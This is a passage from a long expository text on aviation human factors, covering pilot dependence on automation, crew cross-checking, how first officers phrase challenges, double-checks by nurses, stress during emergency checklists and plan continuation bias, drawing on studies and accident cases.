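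The third premise needs some qualification. Parasuraman's participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and Mackworth's did better after a break. People may be able to monitor adequately if the job is designed around their limits, unlike the job Bainbridge described.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. An advisory on manual flying from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach in a simulator. First officers on the long-haul Airbus A340, who make few landings, generally had more difficulty than those on the short-haul A320. The researchers did not assign pilots to aircraft at random, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

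Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a different pattern among 16 Boeing 747 pilots. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If this is typical, a pilot who flies by hand but leaves navigation to the automation is practising the skill he is less likely to lose.

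Automation can make flying safer overall even if crews become worse at handling emergencies. If it made emergencies ten times rarer but crews twice as likely to mishandle the ones that remained, accidents would still fall by four fifths. Fatal accidents have generally declined, according to IATA, which credits automation with making routine tasks more precise and reducing errors. Bainbridge's argument is about the remaining failures, which crews have to handle with little practice.

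### Dependence on automation in airline flying

ICAO addressed these problems in its 2024 *Automation Study Report* (Circular 361). According to IATA, the report treats dependence on automation as a continuing worldwide safety issue. Dependence here means that pilots accept what the automation does without adequately checking that it matches what they intended. Heavy use of automation is not a fault in itself. Massy-Beresford and Broderick, in *ICAO Study*, report that an ICAO working group found many pilots too reliant on automated systems and deficient in basic hand-flying skills.

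ICAO acknowledges that nobody can measure dependence directly. It infers dependence from signs such as poor monitoring of speed or altitude, from airline policies that require automation without giving pilots chances to fly manually, and from pilots' reluctance to fly by hand. These are different things, since a pilot who flies well by hand may still fail to watch the autopilot. Poor monitoring is also weak evidence of misplaced trust, for the reason Moray and Inagaki gave. A pilot who misses a falling speed may have been busy, or may not have understood the automation, as with some of the mode changes that pilots missed in the 747 simulator study.

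IATA recommends that airlines promote manual flying on ordinary flights and train pilots to manage the automation. More manual flying should help with lost skills and confidence. It is less clear that it would make pilots better at monitoring during the rest of the flight, and IATA presents no trial that tested this.

Pilots also have limited opportunities to practise flying manually. Rules often require automation, for instance in airspace with reduced vertical separation between aircraft. Airline policies range from using full automation at all times to encouraging manual flight when the workload is low. In a 2019 IATA survey, only 36 per cent of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

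Some pilots avoid practising manual flying even when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, who said pilots feared that small deviations would show up in the airline's flight data monitoring. A separate analysis at one large airline found that 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The analysis did not compare them with pilots who practised more, so it does not show that automation caused the problem.

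Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Similarly, according to one comment in the airline survey, less experienced pilots tend to practise manual flying less than experienced ones do.

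## Relying on a second person to catch the error

Pilots may trust the automation too much and lose some of their own skills, but an airliner has two pilots, and each is supposed to catch what the other misses. This helps less if they tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose each pilot's check misses 10 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, the second pilot overlooks 10 per cent of the errors that got past the first, so 1 per cent of all errors get past both. But if the second pilot overlooks 60 per cent of what the first one missed, 6 per cent get past both. If crews leave a particular switch in the wrong position 100 times in 100,000 flights, independent checks would leave one of those errors undetected, and dependent checks would leave six. Each pilot misses 10 per cent of errors in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

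Misses can coincide even if the pilots never influence each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. If 100 of 1,000 errors are hard to spot, each pilot might miss 75 of those and 25 of the other 900, which again makes 10 per cent. Both pilots will then miss about 56 of the hard errors (three quarters of 75) and perhaps one of the easy ones. About 57 errors in 1,000 therefore get past both pilots, instead of the ten expected if their misses were independent. Making the hard errors easier to see would help more than adding a third pilot of the same ability, which would still let about 42 through.

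### Why two people miss the same errors

Two pilots in a cockpit have usually trained on the same procedures and seen the same switches in the same positions on hundreds of flights, so they tend to expect the same things. Both pilots on Helios flight 522, for example, would have expected the pressurisation selector to be in AUTO. One pilot can also create an expectation in the other, as when a first officer announces "flaps 5" before the captain looks at the gauge.

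Two pilots often look at the same displays. If an indicator is wrong or hard to read, having a second pilot check it adds little. Other information is readily visible to only one of them. In its 1994 safety study, the NTSB noted that one pilot cannot easily see what the other is typing into the flight management computer, which holds the programmed route. The second pilot may have to rely on what the first says was entered.

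Each pilot may also check less carefully because he trusts the other to catch errors. Two pilots who each miss a third of errors will together miss a ninth, or about 11 per cent, even if their misses are independent. A careful pilot who misses 10 per cent would do slightly better alone.

### How often crews catch deviations

On the 60 flights that Berman watched, somebody noticed and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18 per cent. The rate was 35 per cent for primary procedures such as navigating and setting up systems, 14 per cent for checklists and 6 per cent for monitoring. The other pilot caught nearly two thirds of the 161. Controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11, since he had to speak up if he saw a serious safety problem.

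The rates for particular kinds of deviation varied far more.

| Deviation | Number | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Failure to call for a checklist | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Wrong setting of an aircraft system | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Mistake with the flight management computer | 40 | 16 | 40% |
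| Checklist answer without a proper look | 43 | 7 | 16% |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Poor planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Checklist run without its flow | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Skipped verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews catch a larger share of the deviations that have conspicuous results. A controller who hears a wrong altitude will question it, and both pilots can notice an aircraft turning the wrong way, but a skipped verification usually has no noticeable effect.

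Correcting some of these deviations late also achieves little. A "one thousand to go" call, for example, is of little use once the aircraft has levelled off. If we exclude callouts, skipped verifications and checklists run without their flow, crews caught 147 of the remaining 527 deviations, or 28 per cent. The overall figure of 18 per cent is therefore low partly because Berman included these three categories. That does not explain why nobody corrected some wrongly set systems, because a pilot can reset a switch as soon as anyone notices the error.

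Other studies have found higher rates. In an audit of airline flights, Klinect and colleagues reported that crews caught 36 per cent of errors. Thomas and Petrilli (2006) found that crews in a flight simulator detected and actively managed 63 per cent. Dismukes and Berman say their own rate was lower partly because Berman counted minor deviations. They also argue that a simulator does not fully reproduce the pressures of airline flying or its opportunities for error. Pilots in a simulator also have good reason to expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them look harder. The three figures measure different mixtures of errors, so none of them is a general catch rate for airline pilots.

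Most uncaught deviations did no harm. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, and 460 had no effect they could see. Another 44 put the aircraft in a state the crew had to notice and correct, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

### Captains and first officers

Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 per cent of the deviations made by the pilot flying, while first officers in the same role caught 12.1 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, but Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed as many and kept quiet. Pilots who miss errors need to monitor better, while those who notice errors but don't mention them may need encouragement to speak up.

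Incident reports provide a little evidence that first officers do notice errors. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues analysed 200 reports that pilots sent to NASA between 1992 and 1996. When a crew member detected the error, it was the captain only slightly more often than the first officer, and who was flying made little difference. However, these were errors that somebody eventually detected, often after they had become obvious. In the reports that gave a figure, the aircraft was by then an average of 1,100 feet from its assigned altitude. A first officer might notice an error of that size as readily as a captain but miss the smaller ones that Berman recorded.

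Pilots' own explanations suggest that both noticing and speaking up matter. Orasanu, McDonnell and Davison (1999) asked pilots why they had not challenged errors in a simulator. According to Dismukes and Berman, the most common reason was that the pilot had noticed the error but thought it too minor to need intervention, and the next most common was that the pilot had not noticed it. These are self-reports, and it is less awkward to call an error trivial than to admit having missed it or having been afraid to mention it.

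Staying silent about a minor deviation can be reasonable. A first officer who corrects every small lapse may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking at all. But pilots cannot always tell at the time whether an error will matter. A first officer who lets small errors pass also gets less practice at challenging the captain before a serious one occurs.

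### The NTSB's study of accidents

Investigators have often criticised first officers for failing to monitor or challenge the captain. The NTSB's 1994 study examined 37 major accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. It found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of them. The accident reports lacked the detail to show how often the pilot had failed to notice an error and how often he had noticed it but said nothing.

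The study covered only accidents, so it left out flights on which one pilot corrected the other and landed safely. The 84 per cent is therefore not a failure rate for monitoring. Monitoring failures are also common on flights that end normally. Berman recorded at least one monitoring deviation on each of his 60 flights, though many were much less serious than those in the accident reports. The accident study does show that the second pilot often failed to stop a sequence of errors that ended in an accident.

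First officers made most of the monitoring errors, but their rank may explain less of this than the totals suggest. The NTSB's *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994) reports that first officers made 54 of the crews' 70 monitoring and challenging errors (77 per cent), but also that they were the pilot monitoring on more than 80 per cent of the flights. Their share of the errors is therefore roughly what one would expect if captains and first officers were equally likely to make them in that role.

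Captains were flying on most of the accident flights, which could mean that crews work less well when the captain flies. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that an Australian review of 18 studies reached this conclusion. The review identified three problems: flying takes up attention that the captain needs for making decisions, the less experienced pilot has to do the monitoring, and the first officer may hesitate to challenge a superior. It proposed guidance on when captains should hand over the controls so that they can monitor and manage the flight.

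The accident figures support this idea less than they seem to. Captains may choose to take the controls when the weather is bad or the approach is difficult, and accidents are more likely on those flights whoever is flying. In the incident reports that Sumwalt and colleagues analysed, the captain was flying in 80 cases and the first officer in 70. A simulator study could separate the effect of who is flying from the effect of the flight's difficulty by giving crews the same difficult flight and assigning the roles at random.

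### Hints and commands

In the simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman summarise, captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to correct captains with hints. Both were more likely to challenge risky errors. First officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain by calling his skill or judgement into question.

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, used a written exercise to study the wording more closely. They gave 157 US airline pilots eight short descriptions of mistakes by the pilot flying, such as heading towards heavy rain with thunderstorms in the area. Captains read about a first officer's mistakes, and first officers read about the same mistakes by a captain. The pilots then wrote exactly what they would say.

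A captain typically gave a command, such as to turn 30 degrees right. A first officer was more likely to write a hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", referring to the echo on the radar. A hint points out a problem but leaves the captain to decide what to do. Crew obligation statements, as Fischer and Orasanu call them, fall between commands and hints. An example is "I think we need to deviate right about now", which makes the required action clear but presents it as something the whole crew has to do.

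Pilots became more direct when the situation was riskier. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. Among first officers, crew obligation statements rose from 4 to 16 per cent, but hints remained their most common choice even when the risk was high.

The written answers gave less support to the idea that pilots protect each other from embarrassment. Fischer and Orasanu expected pilots to hint more when a mistake was embarrassing, but captains used both more hints and more commands. First officers became more direct about embarrassing mistakes when the risk was low, and less direct when it was high. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer suggests that an embarrassing mistake is usually also a large one, so some pilots may have responded to its size and others to the captain's feelings. If first officers do become more tactful when risk and embarrassment are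 both high, they are least direct when the captain most needs a clear warning.

Rank had similar effects in other groups. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains were again more direct than first officers, although the gap was smaller than in the United States. Among American women, as among American men, captains favoured commands and first officers favoured hints.

Fischer and Orasanu also asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made the mistakes and to rate how well different corrections would work on them. Both captains and first officers rated crew obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. They also preferred corrections that gave a reason, and found them no less direct. The other pilot can also check whether a stated reason is right.

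These ratings do not show which wording gets the fastest response. The instructions defined an effective correction partly as one that kept a positive atmosphere in the crew, which put commands at a disadvantage. The written exercise also gave pilots time to think, and it recorded only what they said they would say first, not what they would do if the other pilot ignored them.

A first officer faced that problem in Washington in January 1982, when an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. While the crew waited to depart, he commented several times on the ice. As the aircraft accelerated, he said the engine readings did not seem right. The captain said they were. The first officer disagreed again, then said, "Ah, maybe it is." An ice-blocked sensor had made the readings too high.

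The first officer had noticed the problem and mentioned it, but he never proposed stopping the takeoff. Fischer and Orasanu argue that his indirect language may have been one reason he failed. A listener can miss the point of a hint or mistake politeness for uncertainty. Linde (1988) analyzed cockpit conversations and found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions if they were phrased indirectly. The first officer at Washington may also have been unsure, in which case he could have said so and still asked to stop.

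### Does a second person help?

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested the value of a second person more directly by comparing pairs with people working alone. Their paper, *Automation Bias and Errors*, followed up their study of students using an unreliable automated aid. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its advice when the gauges contradicted it. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow the contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss events.

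Both members of a pair had the same aid to rely on, so both had the same reason to stop looking at the gauges. A later simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (2001) found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots. Neither experiment rules out that a second person helps catch other kinds of error, such as a slip by one pilot that the other can see.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. A related effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people checked an automated system less when they believed a partner was checking it too. The pairs found no more of its failures than people working alone.

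The loss of effort may not be visible. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups examined nearly all of each board, took about as long and said they had tried hard. Those working with the robot may have looked at the defects without noticing them.

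People missed 16 per cent of the five defects when working alone and 34 per cent when working after the robot. If two people each relaxed that much and their misses were independent, together they would miss about 12 per cent, only about a quarter fewer than one person working alone. If their misses tended to coincide, the pair could easily do worse than one person alone. The calculation assumes that people relax as much with a human partner as they did with the robot, which this experiment did not test.

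Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In a randomised trial by Kruse and colleagues (1992), the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicine and 2.12 when two nurses checked it. Adding the second nurse cut errors by about 29 per cent. If the first nurse was as careful as when working alone, the second nurse missed about 71 per cent of the errors, even more than in the invented example of the two pilots.

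*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses made an independent one for only 36, or 1 per cent. Nearly all the other checks were "primed", which means the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation. Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

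This result applies mainly to primed checks, because independent checks were too rare to assess. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it. These nurses may have been more careful because they had a particular reason for concern, but they may also differ from nurses who did not choose to check.

Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. All the pairs noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the nurses working alone. Only a third of the pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of those working alone. The study was small, and the difference for the dose could have been due to chance. But the results suggest that a second person can help considerably with an error visible on the label, and less with one that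 takes a fresh calculation to find.

### Getting more from the second person

The trials with nurses suggest that a second signature or a spoken "checked" adds little by itself. The second person needs to look for the error, be able to see it without relying on the first person, and be willing to report it.

Dismukes and Berman praise captains who, before a flight, tell a new first officer, "I expect I will make errors on this flight", and ask him to point them out. This gives the first officer permission to challenge the captain and makes the challenge less embarrassing for the captain. It may help most when the pilots have not met before. Berman recorded an average of 22.4 deviations on flights by crews flying together for the first time, compared with 14.2 for other crews, but the first group had only eight flights and the difference was only marginally significant.

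Specific callouts can also help. On the 11 unstabilised approaches that Berman saw, the pilot monitoring never stated what was wrong and by how much, for example that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast. The airlines did not require this, but Dismukes and Berman suggest that they consider it, because an overloaded pilot who hears a number knows what to correct. A number also gives a first officer something factual to say. "Twenty knots fast" is a hint in Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, since it does not mention an action, but there is little doubt about what it means.

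If the pilot flying does not respond, the first officer needs a next step. Besco (1995) proposed four levels of challenge: probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. In the storm example, a first officer might ask how the captain plans to avoid the storm, then say that it is 25 miles ahead on the present heading. If the captain still does not turn, the first officer could say that they need to turn right now, and finally order the captain to turn. Agreeing on the levels in advance lets a first officer start tactfully and still become more direct if needed. The later steps may also feel less like personal criticism because they are part of a procedure. However, the sequence takes time, and a pilot on a takeoff roll or close to the ground may have to begin with the last level.

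Pilots also need to practise correcting each other. In an ordinary simulator session, the pilot flying may make no mistakes, leaving the other pilot nothing to correct. The NTSB therefore proposed in 1994 that pilots sometimes make deliberate errors. It acknowledged that this could teach bad habits, but thought the benefits outweighed the risk. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also asked for role-playing or simulator exercises after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach. First officers would practise voicing concerns assertively, and captains would learn to lead in a way that supports this.

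Deliberate errors would also help researchers tell whether a pilot missed an error or noticed it and said nothing. They could show captains and first officers the same errors in a simulator, record who challenges them, and then stop the simulation to ask each pilot what they noticed. If first officers noticed as many errors as captains but challenged fewer, reluctance to speak would explain the gap that Berman found.

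Some evidence links good monitoring to better handling of errors. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) reports that crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. But observers may give a crew a lower rating because they saw it mishandle several errors. The comparison also does not show that any particular kind of training would turn a poor crew into a good one.

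Briefings and callouts make a pilot more likely to speak up, but they do not help if both pilots have missed the same error. To catch that kind of error, the second person has to check against different evidence. Suppose a controller assigns an altitude of 24,000 feet, and the first officer hears 25,000, sets it and announces it. If the captain only compares the display with what the first officer said, the two match and he misses the mistake. He can catch it if he compares the display with what he heard the controller say. Similarly, a second nurse can work out the dose from the prescription before seeing the first nurse's answer.

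Air traffic controllers are useful partly because they have separate evidence. They watch the aircraft on radar, so they can see a wrong altitude even if both pilots believe they have set the right one. In Sumwalt and colleagues' reports, controllers helped detect the error in 84 cases, compared with 100 for flight crews and 23 for warning systems on board. We cannot calculate a detection rate from these reports, but they show how often somebody outside the cockpit helped the pilots.

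Separate checks take longer, and some items have only one source of evidence. Pilots can still keep the first answer from influencing the second. For example, the captain could read the flap gauge aloud before the first officer says what it should show. On one of Berman's flights, a first officer entered changes in the flight management computer and waited for the captain to examine them before activating them. Both pilots were looking at the same entry, but the captain had time to compare it with the clearance. The crew handled every such change this way for the rest of the flight.

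## Running a checklist in an emergency

Independent checks take time, and a crew dealing with an emergency may have very little. The crew also has to use a list it hardly knows. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003) reports that pilots practise emergency procedures twice a year or less. In an emergency, the crew has to notice the warning, keep control of the aircraft, identify the fault, find the right list, work through it, and decide when to stop.

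Crews seem to run a checklist well when the emergency resembles their training. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes a review of 107 voluntary incident reports. In that review, "textbook" emergencies were generally single failures that pilots practised often in the simulator and that had a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well, but only six of the other 85.

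The contrast partly reflects how the categories were defined. A good checklist helped an emergency qualify as "textbook", and a case could count as badly handled because the crew's written materials were poor. The counts also come from voluntary reports, so they do not show how often crews succeed.

Stress probably explains some of the difficulty. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, use the word to mean the anxiety people feel when they face a threat and doubt that they can manage it. They reviewed research going back to the Second World War. In most of it, people did simple laboratory tasks under noise, time pressure or the threat of an electric shock. Few studies tested expert pilots, so applying the results to a cockpit takes some guesswork.

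The researchers also listed 212 errors that crews made in 12 airline accidents. They could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure or unfamiliarity, and they had no comparison group of crews who coped.

### Noticing the warning

A horn, a bang or a lurch of the aircraft can startle a pilot. He turns towards it, his heart rate rises, and he briefly stops what he was doing. Surprise, by contrast, happens when events do not match what he expected, even if there is no noise. If he recognises the problem, he may quickly remember what to do, but if he does not and the situation looks dangerous, stress is likely to follow.

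Flight Safety Foundation reports that startled pilots may freeze, or deny what is happening, more often than the industry realises. It bases this on interviews with Australian pilots, a simulator experiment, accident reports and earlier research. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research institute, warns that startle and surprise can also lead to hasty decisions and wrong intuitive actions. The startle reflex is well established, but it is hard to judge how much it contributed to an accident, because a pilot who does nothing for ten seconds may have frozen or may be trying to make sense of a strange fault.

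Many failures, such as a slow rise in engine oil temperature, give no sudden signal. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either the crew received no alert about the hazard or the alert did not help enough.

Crews also have to decide whether to believe a warning. Burian and colleagues cite a study of US aircraft that found 200 false cargo smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. At that rate, the chance of a fire is about 0.5 per cent if the alarm is the only evidence. Diverting is still worthwhile if ignoring a real fire would be more than 200 times as bad as diverting unnecessarily, and a fire in flight can kill everyone on board. But a pilot who has seen several false alarms and never a fire may be tempted to wait.

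### Keeping control of the aircraft

While one pilot works on the fault, the other has to fly. Stress seems to affect flying least, because a highly practised skill needs little conscious attention. Hammerton and Tickner (1968) gave army parachutists a target-tracking task, and only the less experienced ones did worse just before a jump. Stokes (1995) found that stress impaired novice pilots in a flight simulator but not highly experienced ones. Both groups' performance fell equally on a task unrelated to flying, which suggests that practice, rather than a calmer temperament, protected the experienced pilots' flying.

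The accident study fits this pattern, since only ten of the 212 errors involved poor physical execution, such as mishandling the controls. But pilots also have to choose which skill to use and judge whether it is working, and both take conscious thought.

Under stress, pilots might also fall back on their most practised habit when the situation calls for something else. The Helios crew, for example, pulled back the throttles when they heard the horn, as if it were the takeoff warning. Stress could plausibly have this effect, because overriding a habit takes attention and anxiety uses some of it up. But pilots also follow the wrong habit on calm flights, like the crew that continued along its usual airway, so accidents like Helios are weak evidence that stress causes these errors.

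Experiments on whether stress makes habits harder to suppress have given mixed results. In the Stroop test, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. Most readers find it hard not to read the word. If stress generally strengthened habits, the word should interfere more when people are stressed. Keinan and colleagues (1999) found this with social stress, but Houston (1969) found less interference when people heard distracting noise, and Hu and colleagues (2012) found less when people faced the threat of a shock. Of the effects of stress discussed here, the return to habit has the weakest support.

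A crew can also lose control without any failure of flying skill. In 1996 a blocked speed sensor on a Boeing 757 gave false readings to the captain's airspeed display and the autopilot. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttles cut the power, while the pilots got warnings that they were flying both too fast and too slowly. They agreed that the back-up speed display was right, but they never used it to fly the aircraft by hand. Instead, the first officer set the autopilot to hold altitude when there was too little power to do so, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards.

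### Identifying the fault

A pilot usually has to combine several readings to identify a fault. Burian and colleagues warn that stress narrows attention, an effect known as tunnelling, so the pilot may focus on one indicator and miss others that matter.

Some direct evidence suggests that anxiety narrows attention. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) simulated a dive with novice divers in a pressure chamber. The divers' heart rates rose, and they noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision but did just as well on a task in the centre. Hockey (1970) found a similar pattern with loud noise, although noise can distract people without making them anxious.

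Other experiments found the opposite. Morelli and Burton (2009) showed people disturbing photographs and then asked them to track several moving objects among distractors. The stressed participants did worse, apparently because the distractors interfered more. Dismukes and colleagues conclude that stress makes people worse at controlling their attention, which can leave them fixed on one thing or unable to stay focused on anything. A loud alarm could therefore hold a pilot's attention long after he has understood it. This account fits more of the experiments than simple narrowing does, but it makes a particular pilot's behavior harder to predict.

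Of the 212 errors in the 12 accidents, the largest group (50) involved misunderstanding or misjudging the situation. Only 16 involved poor decisions. The researchers suspect that "poor decision-making" may be a catch-all label, and suggest that investigators look more deeply at the mental processes behind such errors.

Designers can underestimate how hard it is to run a checklist in an emergency. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down. Aerospace America reports that these tests left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor set off on the actual flights. It also reports that, according to the NTSB, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing and the regulator had expected.

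Some kinds of failure are consistently harder to handle than others. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, a 2025 MIT thesis that Perez Gago and Hansman issued as a report in 2026, assessed whether each crew responded appropriately to system failures in airliners and other large transport aircraft. It used final investigation reports published around the world between 2000 and 2024, and compared the results with those of a study from the 1990s.

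| Failed system | How crews responded | Did a written alert as the first sign help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic, electrical | Better than in the 1990s | Yes |
| Instruments and navigation, automatic flight | Poorly in both periods | Not substantially |
| Fuel | Poorly in 2000–2024 | Not substantially |

Crews of newer aircraft responded appropriately more often. When they struggled, the failed system was often complex, with effects that were delayed, subtle or in another part of the aircraft. A crew can learn most of what it needs to know from a message that a hydraulic pump has failed, but a message about one faulty sensor may not show which other systems rely on it. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, a faulty altimeter caused the throttles to close.

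The comparison between aircraft generations shows only a correlation, because newer aircraft may also have had better-trained crews or easier failures. Authorities are also less likely to investigate a failure that the crew handled without trouble, so the proportions do not describe failures in general.

### Finding the list and carrying it out

Airlines collect their emergency checklists in a quick reference handbook, and the crew has to find the right one by the name of the fault or warning. One first officer wrote that his captain was having trouble identifying a hydraulic failure and the right procedure in the handbook. The first officer tried to help and missed the point where the aircraft should have been at 11,000 feet. Both pilots had turned to the handbook, so neither was watching the flight path closely enough.

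To run the checklist, a pilot needs working memory, which holds a few pieces of information while he uses them. He might have to remember the last completed step while answering a controller, or work out the landing distance on a wet runway with less flap than usual. Anxious thoughts take up some of this capacity.

There is fairly strong evidence that stress impairs working memory. Luethi, Meier and Sandi (2009) put people through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an audience, and afterwards their working memory was worse than a control group's. Schoofs, Preuss and Wolf (2008) used the same procedure and found that the impairment faded roughly as signs of stress in saliva declined. Nobody knows how large the effect would be in an experienced crew whose aircraft is on fire.

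Pilots can save time by memorising the most urgent steps, but stress may make those steps harder to recall. De Quervain and colleagues (2000) gave people cortisone, which mimics part of the body's stress response, shortly before testing them on pairs of words. The participants recalled far fewer pairs but recognised them as well as before. This supports reading steps from a card when there is time, since a pilot may recognise a step he could not have recalled. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants had learned the words only a day earlier, whereas pilots rehearse their memorised steps over years.

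Sometimes crews hardly have time to open the handbook. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or large parts of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before they landed, mostly from memory. One of the pilots said she had time to consult the printed lists only twice, once for the landing speed and once for the evacuation.

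Even with more time, pilots can lose their place when they move between emergency and normal lists, or forget a consequence that matters only later. A hydraulic failure at cruise altitude may affect the flaps, brakes and steering half an hour afterwards, when the crew is busiest. In the 12 accidents, 36 of the errors were forgotten actions, and another 36 came from poor management of competing tasks. Some electronic checklists can display the right list and mark completed steps, which should help crews find and follow it.

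### Deciding when to stop

A crew may have to leave a checklist unfinished in order to land, and other people can make that harder. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 had serious problems with its flight controls, and its captain discussed diverting to Los Angeles with the airline's dispatcher. The dispatcher said landing there could mean a delay of an hour or more. The captain replied that he was concerned about "overflying suitable airports". The aircraft crashed into the Pacific before it could land. Burian and colleagues think the dispatcher probably did not understand how serious the problem was.

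Crews also put pressure on themselves. Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with a plan when changed circumstances require a new one. It was a recurring theme in a study of 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that the NTSB attributed mainly to crew error. Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) outlined the study in a conference talk, *The Limits of Expertise*, before publishing it as a book in 2007. They used the accident reports and research on skilled performance to examine why any experienced crew might have made the same errors.

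In an article for Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes reported that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents. They trace it partly to how people weigh risks. A captain who abandons an approach is certain to lose time and fuel, but he will probably land safely if he continues. Each safe landing then makes the next risk seem smaller. Pilots also tend to overlook signs that don't fit what they expect, especially when the signs appear one at a time.

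One of the nine was a Southwest Airlines 737 that ran off the end of the runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000. Controllers had brought it in high and fast, and at 1,000 feet it was more than 50 knots too fast. The captain continued the approach, and the aircraft touched down more than 40 knots above its target speed. He later said he had no idea it was going so fast.

This accident is also an example of what Berman and Dismukes call snowballing workload, in which each task or error creates more work and leaves less time to do it. At one point the aircraft was descending at 2,624 feet per minute, fast enough to lose 1,000 feet in about 23 seconds. At the more usual 800 feet per minute, that would take 75 seconds. The crew therefore had much more to correct and less than a third of the usual time to do it. An overloaded crew starts reacting to each event as it comes and stops asking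 whether the plan will work.

In June 1999, an American Airlines crew continued an approach to Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm reached the airport. The pilots changed runways and then the type of approach, which added to their work. They did not finish the landing checklist and forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft brake. The aircraft ran off the runway, killing 11 people.

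These two crews had minutes to change their minds, but nearly two thirds of the 19 accidents involved a situation that required a rapid response, such as a false stall warning just after takeoff. A checklist is little use in those first seconds because the crew has to act before anyone could read it.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows that an aircraft crashed can easily see where the crew should have stopped, but the crew did not know it would crash and may have had several plausible reasons to continue. Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos tried to limit this hindsight bias by considering only what the pilots could have known at each moment. Because nobody can be sure why a particular pilot made an error, they asked what would make pilots in general vulnerable to it.

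This makes the explanations fairer but does not remove all hindsight. The researchers chose the accidents because investigators had blamed the crews. They also worked from reports written after the outcome was known, and had to judge for themselves what other pilots would have done. For some of the sudden emergencies, they say there are no data on what share of pilots would have coped.

The study also lacks a comparison with flights that ended safely. The researchers cite work by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory showing that crews often fly through storm cells on approach. This supports their view that the Little Rock crew behaved much like others, but it also means that continuing usually ends well. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the nine accidents how much plan continuation raises the risk. They would need to compare crews who continued with crews who stopped in similar conditions. Flight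 recorders could supply some of this evidence. MITRE, a US research organisation, has used recorder data to measure how long crews took on each step of a recovery procedure and how much time they had.

### US Airways flight 1549

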